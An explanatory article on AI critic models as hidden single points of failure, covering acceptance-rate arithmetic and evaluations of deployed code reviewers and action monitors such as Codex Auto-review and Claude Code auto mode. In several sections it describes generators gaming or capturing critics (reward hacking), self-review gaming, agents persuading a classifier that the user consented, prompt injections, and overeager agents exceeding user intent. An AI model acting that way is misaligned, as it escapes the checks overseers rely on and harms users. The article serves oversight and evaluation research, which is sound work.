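# Single critic models as hidden points of failure in AI self-correction

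## What is a critic model, and when does a pipeline depend on one alone?

A critic model is an AI model that judges the output of another AI model or its own. The model being judged is the generator, and its output may be an answer, a piece of code, a proof or an action such as sending a payment. Other names for critics include verifiers, judges, reviewers, classifiers and reward models. Developers build critics into pipelines, the chains of steps between a request and a finished result, largely because models now produce more than people can read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer at the company rose 51% in a year, mostly through AI agents, while the share reviewed within a day fell.

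Software development provides an everyday example. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, writes a change and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Many projects require an approval before anyone can merge it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that the code-hosting site's AI reviewer can submit an approval that counts toward that requirement if an administrator turns the option on. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the reviewer to pull requests that bots open, including those from its own coding agent, but that announcement did not cover approvals.

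This arrangement was already routine at one London startup. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of his own company, Bashi AI, for two weeks in October. Excluding automatic dependency updates, 263 changes entered the main code, each approved from an account other than its author's. For 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using the account of the technical lead, Manji himself, and GitHub logged it as an ordinary approval by him. Manji had made some of the decisions that agents submitted for him and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which was which.

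### Three jobs for a critic

A critic can write comments that guide a revision. The generator or a person may then use them to change the work, or may ignore them.

A critic model can also act as a gate, passing on the work it accepts and sending rejected work back or to a more expensive model.

The third job is to supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces several responses to one prompt, the critic scores each, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of what happens when those scores are wrong. The scores may come from another model or from an ordinary program, such as a set of software tests. A wrong reward affects more than the single piece of bad work that a wrong approval at a gate lets through, because it trains the generator to produce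 more work like it.

The same critic often both gives feedback and decides whether work is accepted. SAFE (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) is a system for questions whose answers are scattered over several documents. Its critic checks each reasoning step as soon as the generator writes it, then returns a verdict, a diagnosis and advice on how to fix the step. The generator keeps valid steps and uses the advice to rewrite invalid ones. Meta's reviewing model likewise comments on code for its human authors and also accepts or rejects changes for RADAR, the company's system for merging low-risk code without a human reviewer.

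*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared prompts for six reviewing models on short, self-contained functions. Asking for the verdict alone produced fewer false alarms than also asking for an explanation and a fix. With the fullest prompt, if one program in ten were faulty, about 35% of rejections would be of correct code. A developer can spot these mistakes by reading the explanation, but a gate that receives only the decision has no way to detect them.

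The current line of critics goes back to 2022, when Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, which needs no training. A single model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, for several rounds. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this beat answering in one go by 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task. These early critics only gave feedback, but by 2026 many critics also decided whether work was accepted. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes at Meta and merged over 331,000, although some mechanical edits skip the reviewing model. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of the software company's pull requests are approved automatically, with no human reviewer. In November PyTorch, a widely used open-source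 library for machine learning, began using GreenLight, which lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes GreenLight as an open-source take on RADAR.

### When nothing stands behind the critic

Whether this is dangerous depends on what comes after the critic. If no later step would catch a mistake that the critic wrongly approved, the pipeline depends on the critic alone, and the pipeline's error rate on that kind of mistake can be no lower than the critic's.

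A pipeline can depend on a critic alone for some faults and not for others. At Bashi AI, every change also had to pass an automated test run, so an agent's approval could not let in code that broke a test. But *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* points out that a project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour a change adds, and a change that has already passed those tests will not fail them later. In those 71 cases, the agent's approval was the only check at the merge gate for mistakes in the new behaviour.

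RADAR surrounds its critic, the reviewing model, with other safeguards. A change must also pass eligibility rules, simple automatic checks, a model that estimates risk and a final round of validation. Automatic acceptance requires a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 from the reviewing model and no signs of risk. Adams and colleagues explain that the simple checks use information such as file paths and thresholds, and cannot tell what a piece of code does. The reviewing model is there to judge that. The pipeline therefore depends on this model alone to catch a subtle logic error in a change that looks low-risk, unless validation or Meta's monitoring after release happens to exercise the faulty code.

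Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further in relying on several checks instead of one. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes tests, an AI review, a separate security review, human approval when the risk calls for it, repeated checks at merging, a trial with employees and a quick way to undo a release. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by over 40%. That is decent evidence that the layers work for faults that people notice, such as crashes. But a permission check that lets the wrong user in may go unnoticed for months, and being able to undo a release doesn't help until somebody finds the fault.

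A second check also has to look at something different from the first. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) asks that the system observe the result through a different code path from the one that generated it. One of its examples is a spreadsheet formula that evaluates differently from how it reads. Rereading the formula will not reveal the problem, but opening the finished workbook and looking at the number may. By the same reasoning, a manager who signs whatever the critic has approved is not a second check.

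*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that had one, 59% had reviews only from AI and 10% only from humans. The 59% is at best an upper bound on how often merging depended on AI review alone, because a person may still have read the code first, and the AI reviewer's comments may not have affected the decision.

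### Why the failure stays out of sight

A wrong rejection tends to get noticed because the author objects or the generator tries again, and somebody may look into it. A wrong approval produces the same record as a right one, and nobody reopens work that has passed.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, compared a critic's estimate of error with the true error in a cascade, an arrangement in which a cheap model answers every question, a critic judges the answers, and a stronger model replaces the ones the critic rejects. The questions were school mathematics problems, and the critic did not see their known solutions. The researchers repeatedly retrained the cheap model on the replacements. The critic's estimate of the error in the delivered answers stayed near 3% throughout, while the true figure moved between 14% and 32%. This was a single training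 run with small, older models, so the error curve could easily differ on a repeat, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

More logging would not have helped, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove for training in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Their proof compares two worlds with the same generator and the same critic. Every approved answer is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The critic's verdicts depend only on the prompt and the answer, so they are the same in both worlds, and training runs the same way. The records are therefore statistically identical, and any alarm based on them goes off equally often in both. The proof assumes that the record holds no information about correctness except the critic's verdicts, so it does not cover checks by someone who knows the subject and reads a few approved answers.

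### Verdict against truth

Four things can happen when a critic judges a piece of work. The counts below come from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), in which one model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and a mid-sized model from another company reviewed the solutions.

| | The work is good (52) | The work is wrong (48) |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic approves (72)** | correct approval: 51 | miss: 21 |
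| **Critic rejects (28)** | false rejection: 1 | catch: 27 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong work that the critic approves, here 21 of 48, or 44%. The catch rate is the share of wrong work that it rejects, 27 of 48, or 56%. The false-rejection rate is the share of good work that it rejects, 1 of 52, or 2%. Tanveer counted empty or unreadable reviews as approvals, which applied to 16 of the 100, so part of the miss rate may come from the software around the critic. The acceptance rate is the share of all work that the critic approves, 72%. An operator who doesn't know which work is wrong sees only the row totals, 72 and 28, and can't calculate the other three rates from them.

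Published figures are easy to misread because "false positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature, depending on whether the author thinks of the critic as looking for good work or for faults. Gupta and Joshi use it for a wrong response that the checker rewards, which is a miss. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on using models to hunt for software defects, uses it for a reported defect that does not exist, which is a false rejection of sound code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) treats the critic as looking for good work, so it calls the rejection of correct code a false negative. The meaning of "recall" varies in the same way. In Tanveer's paper it is the catch rate, while for the answer checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey it is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

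### Weak critics and captured ones

A critic is rubber-stamping if it approves good and bad work at nearly the same rate. Missing many errors is not enough to show this, since the critic may simply be bad at the job. A convenient measure is the approval rate for good work minus the approval rate for bad work, which equals one minus the miss rate minus the false-rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi use this measure for training rewards. A perfect critic scores 1 and a rubber stamp scores about 0. The reviewer in the table scores 0.54. Tanveer also tried a much weaker model that could solve almost none of the problems itself. It rejected 2 solutions out of 100, both of them wrong, and approved the other 46 wrong ones, for a score of 0.04.

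More capable critics can come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judged feedback on faulty programs written by high-school students. They approved over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which puts the score below 0.25. Tools in daily use have the same problem. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined AI reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a project. Nearly a third of one product's reviews were short dismissals that didn't address the text. Another tool praised a file's folder structure, but a human reviewer had flagged the file for referring to a folder that did not exist.

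In critic capture, the generator drifts, through training or repeated feedback, towards output that the critic approves whether or not it is good. This can happen even if the critic gets no worse at judging a fixed set of work, as long as it makes a mistake that the generator can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of what the response looks like, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the response, such as its format. A generator cannot learn to trigger random errors.

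The arithmetic of capture is simple. Write *p* for the acceptance rate and *q* for the share of approved outputs that are wrong. If the critic approves everything correct, which Moya and colleagues assume, then the share of all outputs that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). Training on the critic's reward pushes *p* up and takes no account of *q*. Suppose *p* goes from 60% to 80% while *q* goes from 10% to 40%. The reward has risen by a third, and correct outputs have fallen from 54% to 48%. In general, correctness falls whenever

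*p* · d*q*/d*t* > (1 − *q*) · d*p*/d*t*,

that is, when the loss from the worsening mix of approved work outweighs the gain from more approvals. The process can also feed itself, since wrong answers pull harder on training as their share of the approved answers grows. Whether it takes off depends on the model. Sometimes learning to be right also steers the generator away from the wrong answers that pass.

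A rising miss rate does not prove capture, though. Rajput and colleagues kept one critic fixed and gave it answers from generators of increasing size, none of which had trained against it. The miss rate rose from 12% with the smallest model to 55% with one 28 times larger, probably because a better model's mistakes are subtler. To tell the cases apart, one could show the critic wrong work from an unrelated generator of similar ability. A critic that approves almost anything should approve that work too, while a captured critic may well still reject it.

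## What does an acceptance rate tell you about a critic?

An operator can work out a critic's acceptance rate without knowing which work is good, which makes it the easiest number to track. But it depends on the generator as well as the critic. Call the acceptance rate *A*. Let *g* be the share of the generator's outputs that are good, *r* the critic's false-rejection rate and *m* its miss rate. The critic approves a share 1 − *r* of the good outputs and a share *m* of the wrong ones, so

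*A* = *g*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *g*)*m*.

The second term is the wrong work that gets through. Dividing it by *A* gives the share of accepted work that is wrong:

(1 − *g*)*m* / *A*.

For the 100 olympiad solutions discussed earlier, *g* is 0.52, *r* is 1/52 and *m* is 21/48. The formula reproduces the 72% acceptance rate, and 29% of the approved solutions are wrong.

### Same rate, different critics

An operator who knows only *A* has one equation with three unknowns. Very different critics can therefore produce the same figure:

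| | Lax critic | Sharp critic |
|---|---|---|
| Good share of outputs (*g*) | 92.5% | 95.9% |
| False-rejection rate (*r*) | 4% | 2% |
| Miss rate (*m*) | 75% | 10% |
| **Acceptance rate (*A*)** | **94.4%** | **94.4%** |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy of the critic's verdicts | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy of approving everything | 92.5% | 95.9% |

Accepted work from the lax critic's pipeline contains about fourteen times as many errors as accepted work from the sharp critic's. A program that approves a random 94.4% of the work without checking it would also have a 94.4% acceptance rate, however bad the generator is.

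Knowing *g* helps a little, because if a critic approves more outputs than are good, at least the excess must be wrong approvals. The lax critic approves 94.4% of outputs when only 92.5% are good, so wrong approvals make up at least 1.9% of all outputs. The real figure is 5.6%, because the critic also rejects some good outputs, which lowers its acceptance rate.

### Accuracy can mislead too

The lax critic gets 90.7% of its verdicts right, but approving everything would score 92.5%. Approving everything scores well whenever most of the work is good. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had investment bankers check AI-made spreadsheets and presentations against 2,464 criteria. The work met 66.3% of them, so a critic that always answers "met" is 66.3% accurate even though it finds none of the unmet criteria. The researchers instead scored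 critics on how well they found the unmet criteria, which gives this critic a score of zero.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) gives an example in which the more accurate critic misses more rule violations. Two critics checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke the rules. One caught 63 of the 83 and was 85% accurate. The other caught only 47 but was 90% accurate, because it rejected fewer harmless responses. A critic that approved every response would have been more accurate than either, at 91.7%.

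Collot and colleagues recommend choosing critics by 1 − *r* − *m*, the rubber-stamping score introduced earlier, or by balanced accuracy, which ranks critics identically. Their reason becomes clear when the acceptance formula is rearranged:

*A* = *m* + (1 − *r* − *m*)*g*.

When the generator's true quality changes, the acceptance rate changes by 1 − *r* − *m* times as much. If *g* falls by ten points, the sharp critic's acceptance rate falls by 8.8 points and the lax critic's by only 2.1. This sensitivity is a good reason to choose a critic for comparing generators, but a weaker reason to choose one as a gate, because the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. In the example, the critic that Collot and colleagues prefer makes 16 more catches but 64 more false rejections. Whether the extra catches justify the extra false rejections depends on how much harm a violation does.

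Even when a critic's accuracy is high, you can't infer much from it about whether the mistakes are mostly wrong approvals or wrong rejections. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to very hard questions, giving the critic the correct answer each time. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely varied, but the share of mistakes that were wrong approvals fell by 28.9 percentage points with a more detailed prompt and shifted by up to 56.1 points with a change of model. The true accuracy may be somewhat lower than 96.5%, since the reference labels came partly from the critics' own votes, and a mistake that nearly all of them shared would count as correct.

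### *Beyond Consensus*

The lax critic's numbers are close to those of a typical judge in *Beyond Consensus*. In that study, 14 models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged the feedback of all 14 models, including their own. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found that 86.5% to 95.4% of it was valid, depending on the model.

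Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, while most judges caught less than 25%. But it also approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest rate of any judge, while most approved over 96%. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. Acceptance rates also varied widely for the same feedback. For one generator, whose feedback was 92.8% valid, they ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

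To estimate each generator's share of valid feedback without labelling all of it, the researchers first tried a majority vote. Its estimates were off by up to 14.8 percentage points, largely because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. After the researchers repaired most of these, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

A minority veto did better, reducing the worst error to 2.8 points. Under this rule, the panel rejects a piece of feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it, on the reasoning that a rejection from such agreeable judges means more than an approval. The rule still requires human labels, which the researchers needed to find that four was the best threshold.

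The veto is much better at estimating quality than at catching errors. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, but still approved more than two thirds of it. Its estimates were good because its wrong approvals and wrong rejections nearly cancel out. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, the veto wrongly rejects about 4.2% of all items and wrongly approves about 5.2%, so the acceptance rate is only one point too high. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same effect in a single judge, whose 24 mistakes in opposite directions moved the measured rate by four points. A panel like this could be useful for choosing between generators even if it is poor at filtering out invalid feedback.

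The study's most accurate method fits the acceptance formula to every pairing of generator and judge at once. It uses 196 acceptance rates to estimate 42 unknowns: a valid share for each generator, and an approval rate for valid feedback and a catch rate for each judge. It looks for the values that best fit the acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from what the human labels have established. With labels for five generators, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

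Without any labels, the worst error was 15.8 points. The 196 observed acceptance rates cannot settle the 42 unknowns, because different values of the unknowns can produce the same rates. In the rearranged formula, halving every difference in quality between the generators, doubling every judge's 1 − *r* − *m*, and adjusting the miss rates to match leaves all 196 acceptance rates exactly the same, as long as no rate leaves the range from 0 to 100%. Adding more judges doesn't help, because the same adjustment works for them too. Labels for even one generator show how often each judge errs, and with one labelled set the method already matched the best voting rule.

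These judges are now old, and not all critics are lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics that approved only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, to write programs that check other agents' work. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. In the records that the researchers examined, most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. An acceptance rate therefore depends on both the quality of the generator and the behavior of the critic, so a low rate can come from a critic that rejects valid work and a high rate from one that approves work regardless of quality.

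### Correcting the acceptance rate

If an operator knows *r* and *m*, the formula can be solved for the share of good work:

*g* = (*A* − *m*) / (1 − *r* − *m*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test raises the same problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI critics, provided 1 − *r* − *m* is not zero. For a true rubber stamp it is zero, so the acceptance rate gives no information about *g*.

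A critic that barely discriminates is nearly as bad, because the correction divides by a very small number. Suppose half the work is good, the false-rejection rate is 4%, and the operator's estimate of the miss rate is off by two points:

| True miss rate | Estimated *g* if *m* is 2 points too low | If *m* is exact | If *m* is 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| 90% | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |

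In general, a small error in *m* shifts the estimate of *g* by (1 − *g*)/(1 − *r* − *m*) times that error, in the opposite direction. A small error in *r* shifts it by *g*/(1 − *r* − *m*) times that error, in the same direction. When most work is good, an error in *r* therefore matters far more than an equal error in *m*. For the lax critic, mistaking a false-rejection rate of 4% for 5% moves the estimate of *g* from 92.5% to 97.1%.

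In practice *r* and *m* come from a limited set of outputs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how much uncertainty this adds. If the critic has judged *n* outputs, and people have separately labelled *n*₁ good and *n*₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)² *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*₀ + *g*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁] / (1 − *r* − *m*)².

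The three terms are the sampling errors in *A*, *m* and *r*. Judging more outputs shrinks only the error in *A*. If each of the two critics from the earlier table has 100 labelled good outputs, 100 labelled wrong ones and an unlimited supply of verdicts, the 95% margin of error for *g* is about 3 percentage points with the sharp critic and 17 with the lax one. An operator with the lax critic would get a better estimate by ignoring it and having people label 200 randomly chosen outputs, which gives *g* to within 4 points.

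Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of human labels on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. Human labels alone gave more precise estimates than correcting any of the seven critics tested, although the corrected estimates from Claude Opus 4.6 were almost as precise. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, correcting even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than labels alone.

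They also show how to divide the labelling effort. If the critic approves most work, labelling good outputs improves the estimate of *g* more than labelling wrong ones. That helps measure the generator, but evaluating a gate requires *m*, which can only be estimated from wrong outputs. Too few labels of either kind can produce impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

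The correction also assumes that *r* and *m* are the same in use as they were on the labelled set. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the generator's quality changes, as long as the critic's error rates stay the same, but those rates often change too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the critic. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the critic was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a 1 − *r* − *m* of 0.09 against 0.38. The raw acceptance rates put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

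Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled average and gives the critic's verdicts less weight the worse the critic is. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports the extreme case in a deployed AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. With *A* and *m* at 1 and *r* at 0, the correction becomes zero divided by zero. The AI judge often described such defects in its notes, but nobody had connected its quality scores to the gate.

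### When the rate changes

A change in the acceptance rate is no easier to read. For small changes,

Δ*A* ≈ (1 − *r* − *m*)Δ*g* + (1 − *g*)Δ*m* − *g*Δ*r*.

The rate can rise because the generator improved, because the critic started missing more errors or because it stopped rejecting good work. Suppose *g* is 90%, *r* is 4% and *m* is 40%, so that *A* is 90.4% and 4.4% of accepted work is wrong. Any of these changes would raise *A* to 93.4%:

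| What changed | From | To | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good share of outputs | 90% | 95.4% | 2.0% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 70% | 7.5% |
| False-rejection rate | 4% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

Chance is a fourth explanation. If the critic judges 200 outputs a week, its acceptance rate will differ by three percentage points or more between two weeks about 30% of the time, even if nothing has changed.

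An acceptance rate can rise for several reasons at once. A stronger generator produces more good work, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot, as in the experiment by Rajput and colleagues. Both effects push the rate up, and an easier mix of tasks can raise it too.

An operator may also have replaced the critic. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that the new critic may be more capable, have different biases or fail on different kinds of task, and that the software may read its replies differently. In their experiment with debating critics, the software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first of two answers and kept no record of when it did so, so they could not tell how much of the change in verdicts came from the debate.

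Running the old and new critics on the same saved outputs helps narrow down the cause. If their acceptance rates differ by more than chance allows, the critic or its software is at least part of the cause. If the rates match, the cause is more likely the generator or the tasks, although two critics can approve equally often and still disagree about which work is good. The comparison also can't be used to distinguish a better generator from one whose errors have become harder to catch. Distinguishing them requires knowing some of the work that is wrong, either by seeding errors, which measures *m* directly, or by having people read a sample of approved work. The sample need not be large. If someone carefully checks 100 randomly chosen approvals, the chance of finding no errors is about 65% with the sharp critic and 0.2% with the lax one.

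## How well do the automated reviewers now in use perform?

Two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, come with critics from the same companies. One Codex critic reviews finished code changes. Another, Auto-review, decides whether the agent may take a risky action, and Claude Code's auto mode does a similar job. Most of the published figures come from the companies' own tests, but outside researchers have also tested Auto-review and auto mode.

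### Codex code review

OpenAI runs this reviewer on every internal pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the reviewer receives the proposed change and can read the rest of the repository and run code. It then decides which problems deserve a comment. The author can fix the code or ignore the comment, because the reviewer cannot block a merge. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, calls it "an additional reviewer" and leaves enforcement to tests and required approvals.

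OpenAI preferred precision, the share of comments that are correct, to recall, which here means the catch rate. It accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more faults, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. If *P* is the probability that a comment is correct, the value of posting it is

*P* × (cost avoided) − (cost of checking the comment) − (1 − *P*) × (cost of a false alarm).

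Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If catching the fault would save two hours, the comment is worth posting once *P*, the probability that it is correct, exceeds about 21%. If catching it would save only 20 minutes, *P* has to exceed 75%. A pull request without comments may therefore still contain faults that the reviewer left out because they were too uncertain or too minor.

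The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. The last two figures measure how often authors act on comments, which is only a rough guide to how often the comments are right. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. She once spent an hour on a comment she thought was wrong before finding that it was correct. The reviewer's miss rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many of the other 64% of pull requests contained faults.

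At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so the model might learn to write code that gets past its own review. OpenAI cannot measure this directly. As a proxy, it compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in machine-written and human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

That is weak evidence against gaming. Gaming would produce a gap in the same direction as the one between 46% and 53%, although people may also give Codex different kinds of work. Equal figures wouldn't rule out gaming either, because Codex could be making more mistakes than people and hiding more of them. In a separate test on known faults, the reviewer found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time for reasoning. Codex's mistakes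 may be subtler, or the reviewer may share the blind spots that produced them. Controlled experiments on self-review are needed to distinguish these explanations.

OpenAI also keeps the critic that supplies rewards in training separate from the reviewer it ships. The training critic should catch as many mistakes as possible, with less concern for false alarms, and it can use extra information about the task. The shipped reviewer has to infer what a developer wanted from incomplete instructions, and developers stop trusting it if it raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that if one critic did both jobs, the generator could learn to get higher rewards from it by writing overly cautious or stylised code, which would make later reviews worse. Separation also helps because the shipped reviewer may not share a quirk that the generator learned to exploit in the training critic,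 but this benefit is limited as long as the shipped reviewer and the generator are the same model.

Teams differ in how much they rely on the AI reviewer. Trębacz said in her talk that some people had begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to deploy. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that went further, building a product of about a million lines without writing any code by hand. Its agents revise each change until all the AI reviewers approve it. Human review is optional, and the agents often merge the change themselves. Automated tests also check the code, but Codex wrote those too, so the AI reviewers may be the only check on a fault that the tests don't cover.

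Codex often reviews its own work outside OpenAI too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers public pull requests that an AI agent wrote and an AI tool reviewed. Among these, Codex reviewed about 54% of the ones it had written. The researchers did not measure whether the reviews were correct, and people may have reviewed the same changes.

Srikanth reports the closest thing to a newer catch rate. OpenAI tested the reviewer on changes that broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on renaming a message that other software depends on. The reviewer found 58.3% of the problems it was supposed to find without the written rules and 98% with them, so many of its misses came from a lack of information about the project.

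### Codex Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and it has to ask permission to go beyond those limits. With Auto-review on, a separate Codex agent answers these requests in place of the user. A wrong approval takes effect at once, because the agent reviews each action just before it happens.

According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the exact action the agent is requesting and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and its tool calls with their results. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex passes the reason to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent has to find a safer approach or ask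 the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's current turn.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

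The seven denials show that Auto-review rarely gets in the way. It cannot have rejected more than seven good requests, so if nearly all the requests were harmless, its false-rejection rate was at most about 1%. It also cannot have caught more than seven harmful ones. How many it missed depends on its catch rate, which the snapshot does not reveal. If all seven denials were correct, the rough numbers would be:

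| True catch rate | Harmful requests among the 720 | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 1 |
| 50% | 14 | 7 |
| 10% | 70 | 63 |

If some of the denials were mistakes, the estimates in each row shrink in proportion. The four safer alternatives don't prove that the denials were correct, because an agent can often find another way to do a harmless task too.

OpenAI estimated Auto-review's catch rate on synthetic cases because dangerous requests are rare in its real traffic. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the cases in which an overeager agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of the prompt injections, in which instructions planted in a file or web page hijack the agent. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the prompt injection figure to 90.2%, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. On the hard version of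 the MonitoringBench benchmark, Auto-review caught 96.1% of runs of actions, but a run counted as caught if Auto-review rejected any one action in it.

If real requests resemble the synthetic ones, the first row of the table is about right and roughly one of the 713 approvals was harmful. OpenAI does not treat Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

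### Claude Code auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a critic that is a classifier, which judges actions before Claude Code carries them out. Claude Code allows read-only tools without this check. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can review and undo them later. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

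The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, Claude Code goes ahead. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same information, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

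The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. An agent could use its explanations to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed, and planted instructions usually enter through tool results. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls reduced misses further, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Without tool results, however, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels a computing job by number looked the number up or invented it.

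Anthropic's March results were:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-rejection rate, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false rejections but cannot reduce misses. It caused more than half of the final misses on the overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

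The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on those.

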